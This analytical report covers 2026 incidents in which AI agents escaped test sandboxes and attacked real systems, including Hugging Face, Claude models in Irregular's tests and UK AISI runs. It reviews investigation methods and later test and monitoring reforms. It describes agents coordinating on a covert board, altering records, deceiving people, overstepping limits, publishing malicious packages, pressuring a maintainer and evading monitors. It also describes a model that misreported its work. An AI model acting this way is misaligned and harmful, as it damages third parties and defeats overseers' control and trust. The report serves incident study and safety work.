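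The figure of 7% is probably too low, because the search that produced it missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. Subtle alterations would also be harder to find than crude ones, so any undiscovered cases may not be as easy to spot as the known ones. The investigators' best argument against large-scale falsification is that they found no partly concealed alterations. If some agents had managed to rewrite their records undetectably, others would probably have partly succeeded, and traces of those attempts should have survived.

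The same argument is weaker for the days after 13 July. By 19 July, the agents had administrator rights over the machines that hosted the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so agents could have edited messages before then. The investigators thought this unlikely because they saw several failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones. But they had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

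Accidents also damaged the evidence. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computer environment had restarted and lost recent work. The files gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators found moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, then estimated when other actions took place from their position between those moments. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that the investigators could check this method, which worked well in most cases.

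An investigator should therefore not rely on a transcript alone when the agent could reach the system that recorded it. In this case, the investigators could check the transcripts against the message board and, for some technical details of the break-in, against Hugging Face's own timeline. A victim's log is particularly useful because the agent would have to compromise a second organisation to change it. Even such a log needs some checking here, because the agents had compromised Hugging Face.

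### Analysts from the same family as the suspects

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full time. The investigators had six days on site and gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that about 5% of the attackers had run on.

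These analysts ran twelve searches across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack or deceiving people. They produced well over a thousand pages of findings. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators checked what they could by hand, but short extracts made little sense without context, and the agents on the board wrote in a private jargon.

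Some of the analysts' mistakes were ordinary errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Better instructions reduced such errors, and repeated runs can expose some of the rest.

Bias is harder to deal with. Wijk described the analysts as "very credulous", and the report gives an example. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the board. Semafor pointed out that the board consisted of the other attackers. Repeating the analysis with the same model would not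 remove this bias, since every copy is likely to share it.

The investigators also considered whether the analysts might have lied to them. This was plausible because the incident under investigation consisted of agents helping strangers to cheat. Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity only weeks earlier, and reading about that activity might have prompted it to do so again. The investigators saw no sign of deception, but Cotra told Axios that they could not rule it out.

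Some findings depend on these analysts much more than others. The figures of 70,000 messages and 1,200 agents are fairly safe, because a plain text search can count the messages on the board and identify the agents that used it. The figure of 700 attackers comes from an AI search, but joining an attack leaves many traces, and a few misjudged transcripts would not change the total much. The report's most reassuring finding, that agents rarely tried to deceive people, is much less secure. It relies on a lack of hits from a model that had trouble recognising deception, and the investigators say they cannot rule out stronger examples.

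Investigators could measure this weakness next time by planting transcripts with known deception among the real ones and counting how many the analysts flag. They could also give the same material to an unrelated model. Using a rival company's model would raise confidentiality problems, but OpenAI could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it kept the right to remove any other information that was not already public. Almost nothing about an internal test is public, so this right covered most of what the investigators had learned.

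The known redactions were limited. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures on the agents' budgets, some details of method, and context on how it had trained and used the research model. The last of these matters most to anyone looking for the cause. According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else of importance to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can at least learn from it when something important is missing.

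The statement does not cover changes of emphasis. OpenAI commented on successive drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Accident investigators also let companies comment on drafts, and comments often catch mistakes. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

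The authors deserve credit for disclosing this, but it is a serious limitation. Readers can check the report's conclusions against its evidence, but they cannot tell whether the authors softened or omitted anything in the hope of being invited back. NTSB investigators do not face this pressure because they do not need an invitation.

### An excellent precedent?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents, and OpenAI's spokesperson also called it an important precedent. They have a good case on speed and raw evidence. Outsiders began work 18 days after the attack, while OpenAI was still investigating, and published 28 days later, about as quickly as an NTSB preliminary report. They read more than a thousand transcripts with the chains of thought intact and published findings that embarrassed the company. Without their inquiry,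 the public would have had only OpenAI's own report, which covered the whole two months but in less depth.

Critics commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the team far too small and pointed out that it could not run ablations. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the same people again. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they saw that the agents had begun to coordinate before the period covered by the transcripts. Others replied that OpenAI had twice extended the visit and that a limited outside report was much better than none.

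The report could fairly be described as an independent analysis within an inquiry that OpenAI controlled. The critics were right about that control. OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, had to approve its questions, supplied all its internal evidence and could cut the published text. But the facts do not support the claim that the report was in no sense independent, because the investigators wrote their own analysis, tested whether OpenAI's data was complete, found that it was not, and got more. Withdrawing in protest would have made the inquiry's limits more conspicuous, but the altered transcripts might then have stayed unknown outside the company.

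Trade secrets explain some of the restrictions, but probably not all of them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Confidentiality can justify not publishing the research model's training methods, but it is a poor reason to stop investigators from examining what happened in the week after 13 July, because OpenAI could have redacted those findings too.

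In a second project at OpenAI, outside evaluators saw more of the company than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, but they could tell the public much less. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified the company's fixes.

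Whether the attack inquiry sets a good precedent depends on what later agreements adopt from it. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which covers an initial eight weeks, is a clear improvement on three short visits. But in October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could see and publish.

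In November, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside groups, including METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found the terms uneven. Apollo Research, which tests models for safety risks, will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff it can interview and may withhold information to protect intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its tone with care, but these restrictions come from the announcements. Cotra, who had praised OpenAI's openness in August, told Axios soon afterwards that the industry needed rules "enforced uniformly and fairly".

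## What changed in testing after the Hugging Face attack

On 20 July 2026, the day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began changing how it tests its models. Over the next four months it announced two pauses in training, wider monitoring, a new test for cheating, and safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. The attack was one reason for these changes. Another was that OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, which it came to believe could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance.

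### What OpenAI changed, and when

Day 0 in this table is 11 July, when agents began extracting files from Hugging Face. Where OpenAI gave no start date for a change, the table uses the announcement date, so the change may have taken effect earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Day | Status | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Block on ExploitGym; network access cut for research machines running agents' code | 9 | In force at once; some work later resumed case by case | OpenAI's security response |
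| 7 August | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | 27 | In force | Astra's hacking ability |
| 18 August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 38 | Completed | The attack and Astra |
| 18 August | Hold on the largest planned training run | 38 | Lifted on 28 August | The attack and Astra |
| 18 August | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | In force | OpenAI's own inquiry |
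| 18 August | Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | 38 | Promised, without a date | The attack and Astra |
| 1 September | Test for cheating, built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks | 52 | Run before Astra's release; no pass mark announced | OpenAI's own inquiry |
| 3 September | Alignment test that can block a model from internal use | 54 | In force | The attack and Astra |
| 21–27 September | Second pause, for the most capable models | 72–78 | Announced | A new escape on 20 September |
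| 28 September | Safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues | 79 | Proposed | OpenAI's own work after the attack |
| 18 November | Safety cases, reviews between stages, and no live internet in frontier training | 130 | In use, according to OpenAI | The attack |

The first measures were emergency fixes. In its initial disclosure, OpenAI (2026) accepted that stricter controls would slow its research. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

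OpenAI announced the first training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the time to strengthen its research systems, try to break into them, and extend its monitoring. As it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the largest run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but held back some smaller experiments.

The monitoring rule is the clearest change to an evaluation requirement. OpenAI had previously monitored its internal coding agents and many of its frontier training runs, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. Under the new rule, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. An alert about a critical security boundary goes to staff at any hour. They are expected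 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but in August it still depended on people. According to OpenAI's technical report, engineers were still working on a way to end an evaluation if nobody answered the alert. The monitoring rule was revised at most 38 days after the attack. The revision came 98 days after 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others in the shared software store.

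The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework has taken longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that it was under way. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, described OpenAI as still working on a framework for its new training practices.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an aspiration. Its guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents, along with technical safeguards and operating practices. If OpenAI enforces the part on investigation, an unexplained incident could stop a training run. Permission to continue would then depend on investigation more directly than under any earlier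 change.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced by 18 November. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. In August, it still allowed, case by case, some research work to fetch live web pages.

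The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. If OpenAI's August targets still apply, responding to an alert that needs a human decision could take about an hour in all. That would still be a large improvement, since the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first code on a Hugging Face server to control over parts of several clusters.

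### Who prompted the changes

The outside report did not cover remedies, and its publication cannot have caused the August pause, which OpenAI had announced eight days earlier. But OpenAI had already read drafts by the investigators, and it acknowledges in its technical report that their work informed its analysis. Their findings about agents' collaboration may have influenced some changes before publication, though the documents do not show which ones.

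OpenAI's own inquiry is better documented. Its staff reviewed millions of model runs and found that probing of out-of-bounds systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, as had serious unauthorised communication between agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI matched these findings with remedies, such as training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is broken.

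Public pressure mostly concerned disclosure and help for defenders. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. This pressure may have led to a fuller published account, but there is little sign that it determined the new test rules.

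Some of the changes would probably have come without the attack. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, OpenAI said it had earlier paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that existing tests missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests before restoring limited access. It has also acknowledged that many of the alignment methods it expanded after the attack were in development well before it.

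### From broken tasks to a rule

Both inquiries concluded that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs have no working exploit of the intended kind. In OpenAI's own results, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

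Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very hard but possible, and some broken tasks may not be among them. If the creators' estimate holds for all 898 tasks, at least 269 cannot be solved as intended, so models must have obtained correct answers to at least 71 of those some other way. Removing every unsolved task would not be enough to repair the test.

The problem also began in training, where a broken task can teach a model to misbehave. The agent that left the first message in May needed a protein file it had no permitted way to get. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but couldn't set the time through its interface. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

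OpenAI's published plan covers how the agent responds to such tasks, but does not require anyone to check the tasks first. A rule requiring that check might look like this:

**Illustration only: this is not an existing or proposed rule.**

| Part | What the rule would require | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | The developer demonstrates an intended solution to each task in the same environment that agents will use. It labels any other task "unproven", limits the agent's budget on it, and lets the agent report it as broken without losing marks. | An auditor picks 59 tasks at random from those labelled valid and reruns their solutions. If all 59 work, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the tasks are broken. |
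| Isolation | No agent can reach the internet or another agent, directly or through a shared service. | Before each round of testing, a model at least as capable as the one under test tries to escape and to read a message planted on a neighbouring machine. Either success blocks the round. |
| Stopping | Any forbidden contact pauses the whole round within five minutes. Only someone outside the testing team can approve a restart, after recording the cause. | The auditor runs unannounced drills and compares the log of alerts with the log of pauses. |

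The stopping rule would have mattered most in this case. On 27 June, 14 days before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Under the illustrative rule, they would have had no discretion to let it continue.

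The validity rule could hide what a model can do. Testers need some tasks that nobody has solved to learn whether a model can exceed the best human hackers, and a small budget may be too little for the model to solve them. A developer might reasonably allow larger budgets for unproven tasks, but only in its most isolated environment. The isolation check is also risky, because testers ask a capable model to escape. Staff would need to watch the check live, with a second barrier around the first.

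Testers could easily add instructions that tell agents plainly where the limits are. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall by more than 99% when they ran with the tools and standing instructions it uses in its products. An agent can obey such limits and still attack its assigned target, so stating them need not weaken a hacking test. However, the result comes from OpenAI's own simulations, and a model trained to persist at all costs might respond differently.

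### Whether the changes worked

OpenAI had tried a narrower repair before the attack. On 5 and 6 July it rebuilt the software store, removed a shared password and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. About 47 hours after the new store came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. Cotra of METR told Axios that relying only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", because the agents would be much more capable in six months.

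The new test for cheating measures the agents' behaviour instead. OpenAI added *honeypots*, decoy targets that a model can attack instead of solving its task, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, whereas Astra never did. Of the new evaluations, this one follows most directly from the incident, and OpenAI completed it before releasing its next flagship model.

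Astra's clean result is encouraging but limited. If OpenAI had run 198 independent tests, zero failures would still have been consistent with a true failure rate of about 1.5%. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI updated Astra's system card on 9 September to clarify how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and to the incident. It also warned that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

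Monitoring has a similar weakness. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so it is unsurprising that they do well on that incident. Detection was also only part of the original failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

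Monitors may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and had more control over what it wrote there. When instructed to evade monitors, Astra could sometimes do so. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but some of that difference could be because Astra revealed less to the monitors.

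On 20 September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This was 71 days after the attack and 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under the new requirements. OpenAI announced a second pause the following week. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the escape and the pause.

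The escape is good evidence that the isolation was still incomplete, but weaker evidence about the other changes. Querying a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into a company, and OpenAI disclosed the escape within about a week. In the earlier case, OpenAI's disclosure came 56 days after the agents first gained unintended internet access through the software store. The faster response may mean that monitoring and escalation had improved, but one incident is not enough to rule out luck or much closer attention after July.

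The second pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop valuable work again, but not that the next set of controls would hold. OpenAI alone decided when those controls were good enough. The ban on live internet access during frontier training, announced in November, is a more lasting fix for the gap, provided that agents cannot find another route out.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, came from a different problem. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the second pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

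OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that poor behaviour in tests can now block a release, which it did not do for the GPT-4o update that flattered users. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so skipping its successor probably did the company less harm than delaying a long-awaited model would have. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 failed a fixed requirement or whether managers weighed the results and chose not to release it.

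The regression also suggests that Astra's better behaviour was fragile. A later model in the same series lost some of it within weeks, so each new version needs its own tests. OpenAI planned to train future models from the same base as GPT-6.1, which it was still withholding in November.

### Other developers and standards bodies

The case has had less effect on test requirements outside OpenAI. Fortune reported in September that Anthropic had built a similar monitoring tool, but the company was also responding to break-ins by its own models. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

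According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could eventually require all its members to pass a test based on what one company learned. Whether it changes anything will depend on what its standards require and who checks compliance.

OpenAI has also proposed common limits that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. This is a sensible start given Astra's results, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

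## Breaches during cyber tests at Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had attacked real organisations in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Google and Meta also had cases involving Irregular. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people in its own tests.

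### The incidents Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all of the company's cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July they had identified three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. It was still trying to reach one of the three organisations, and the other two had not noticed the intrusions.

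Each test's prompt asked Claude to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's machine and set no limits on where it could look. The prompt said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes.

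| Model | How the test went wrong | What the model did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried eight times to exit the task and could not | Found a password on a third party's machine, became its administrator and collected more credentials |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model had trouble reaching its target, which shared its name with a real website | Took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
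| Mythos 5 | Test documents told staff to install a Python package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 systems ran |
| Internal research model | The model could not reach its target | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application |

In three of the four cases, the model could not reach its intended target and looked for another. OpenAI's agents had also cheated when they faced tasks they could not solve.

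Mythos 5 made the most extensive attempt to get out. It needed an email address to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To sign up for one, it tried to buy a phone number with payment credentials and cryptocurrency. This failed, but it eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems that ran the package was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.

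A week after it began its review, Anthropic published its first explanation, that the models had simply believed their targets were simulated. It corrected that explanation 41 days later. Anthropic could have left the cause undetermined in July, as the NTSB does in its preliminary reports, and still warned other developers just as quickly.

### Searching for incidents nobody reported

Anthropic described its July review as proactive, since none of the victims had contacted it. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out that the earliest of the first three incidents, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. The office also objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

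The criticism is fair for the period before July. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A search for break-ins has to cover every run, because a random sample can easily miss rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of the 141,006 runs and recognised every breach it saw, it would have had a 10% chance of catching a given incident confined to one run, and a 47% chance of catching at least one of the six runs with breaches. Raising the second figure to 95% would have meant reviewing about 55,000 transcripts. Sampling is useful for measuring how often a model does something common.

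Anthropic's July search missed the runs that included the January incident. It used AI agents to check transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online, but the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests had internet access. A later search of 481 million transcripts looked for traces of internet use, such as public network addresses, in the transcripts themselves. This design was better because it did not depend on anyone knowing how the tests were set up.

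The wider search found all four known incidents again, but this is limited evidence that it would catch others. Even in a fair test, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. This test was not fair, because Anthropic's staff already knew what the four incidents looked like.

Other testers' clean results need similar caution, because Anthropic's initial scan had seemed complete. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

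A company that finds an incident in its logs must still decide whether to disclose it. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, notes that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

### METR's inquiry

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information. Its terms are much broader than OpenAI's were after the Hugging Face attack.

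An investigator needs earlier and later transcripts to tell whether an incident was a one-off. A review limited to April through July would have missed the January incident, though that period would have seemed sensible when Anthropic made its first disclosure. In July Anthropic had also discussed letting METR run the relevant models, which would allow METR to check Anthropic's results by repeating its experiments.

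Staff who have permission to share confidential information may still stay silent for fear of legal trouble. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim of an AI agent filed a criminal complaint. METR cannot promise engineers that what they tell it will stay out of such a case.

If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by 28 November. An extension is the most likely explanation, since Anthropic had said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. So far, the public account of why the models attacked comes from Anthropic, and no change to a test can be attributed to METR's conclusions. The inquiry's only visible effect is the discovery of the January incident.

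METR did publish a different report on Anthropic that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the incident inquiry. Still, it shows how redaction can limit a report even when the investigators have excellent access. METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

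METR could still publish its main conclusions, say which of them depended on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow its research down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would give competitors a road map.

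METR had much more freedom in a review for which it had seen much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. Companies may well cut more when outsiders know more, but two reports on different subjects don't establish a pattern.

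The incident report could face the same problem. METR could describe the attacks without revealing much commercially valuable information, as long as it protected the victims. But explaining which training tasks made Mythos 5 reckless would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and other developers would need that information to avoid the same mistake. If Anthropic redacts the explanation, METR should at least be able to tell readers which conclusions they have to take on trust, as it could in November.

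Standing access might reduce the time investigators lose negotiating. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers would have access to internal systems for safety reviews. If that access covers incidents, the researchers could save logs on the first day instead of negotiating terms while the logs expire.

### One contractor, several clients

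Irregular built all four of the evaluations in which Claude attacked real systems. It is also connected to the Google and Meta cases, so an investigator would want to know whether the incidents at the three developers had a common cause.

The link to Irregular does not by itself prove that its tests are worse than other contractors', because a firm that tests models for several leading developers will be involved in many incidents anyway. To compare them, an investigator would need to know how many runs each client made in Irregular's environments and how many of those had unintended internet access, along with the same figures for other contractors.

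No single client has those figures. Anthropic can search Claude's transcripts and its own correspondence with Irregular, but not Google's or Meta's. From inside Anthropic, the failure looked like a misunderstanding with a partner, and the obvious remedy was to agree the settings more carefully next time. If several clients' tests had the same fault, a better explanation might be that Irregular had a faulty template or default setting, which it could correct once for everyone. Anthropic cannot tell from its own records which explanation is right. An inquiry confined to Anthropic could therefore be thorough and accurate, and still recommend a remedy that leaves other developers exposed.

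Irregular is better placed to make the comparison, and it has been conducting its own investigation. But it has a commercial interest in the answer, and its clients may not want it to tell other clients about their tests. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. That is a good attitude for a company repairing its own procedures, but it doesn't help establish what went wrong at the contractor.

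An outside body could compare companies if they all gave it access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR internal models and unpublished information for a study in May, which documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. The same approach could work for a shared contractor, but the contractor and each client would have to agree to let METR use one company's records to interpret another's, and any of them could refuse.

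Comparing the incidents also helps to rule out causes. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain what happened there.

### The UK institute examines its own tests

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI made 122 test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports misbehaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If both counts use the same definition, the other models misbehaved in one of 79 runs, so which model was used mattered as well as the open connection.

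In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says nobody was harmed. Under the OECD's definitions, that would make it a hazard rather than an incident, but AISI still treated it as serious.

AISI published its incident report on 4 August, ten days after the first run, while Anthropic had taken at least 85 days to notice its April incident. AISI had far fewer runs to read and was testing just after OpenAI's disclosure, which gave every tester reason to look closely. But AISI still gave its models an internet connection, even though the disclosure was a public warning about what agents might do with one.

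The timing also shows a gap in how developers warn the people who test their models. AISI's runs began two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations and ended two days before Anthropic publicly explained why. Requiring developers to alert every outside tester as soon as they halt tests for safety reasons would impose very little burden. The requirement should apply before the developer knows the cause, as the FAA's emergency orders do.

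AISI used to give models internet access as standard in its cyber tests because it makes the tests more realistic. A model with no connection cannot look up a known flaw or download a tool, so the results may understate what an attacker could do with it. AISI no longer provides access as standard and has tightened its isolation and monitoring. This change was in place by 23 October, at most 90 days after the first run.

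AISI is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but here it was also investigating its own decisions, a conflict of interest that the NTSB's independence is meant to prevent. AISI partly made up for this by publishing a further analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published its own. The two organisations have opposite incentives, since AISI would look better if the model were at fault and Anthropic would look better if the test were. Readers can therefore be more confident in the findings the two analyses share than in those of either analysis alone.

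### New rules for test environments

| Date in 2026 | Body | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stops all cyber evaluations |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Resumes internal cyber evaluations, with stronger isolation and a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Resumes external cyber evaluations, under new rules for outside testers |
| By 9 September | Anthropic | Adds tests based on the incidents to its checks before release |
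| By 23 October | AISI | No longer provides internet access as standard in cyber tests |

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most had resumed by 31 August, but some remained paused pending human review or a better monitor.

The rules for outside testers address the failures in these incidents. A test should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no connection except to the model, and someone should verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before the first run, the tester should have the model try to escape under close supervision and should confirm that the task is solvable in principle. The plan OpenAI published after the Hugging Face attack did not include a check that tasks are solvable. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should end any run that crosses them.

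The prompt should also state those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. If that claim is false and the model finds a working website, it can take this as a sign that the website is fake. An instruction to stay offline still applies when the connection works.

Anthropic has experimental evidence that training models on broken tasks is dangerous. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while the version from before this training did not go nearly as far. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real attacks.

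The new rules are weakest on who checks that testers follow them. The original failure was a mistaken belief about how a partner had set up its machines, and the same mistake could happen again if Anthropic accepts a partner's word that its setup is correct. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. The most useful check would be for Anthropic itself to try to reach the internet from inside each environment.

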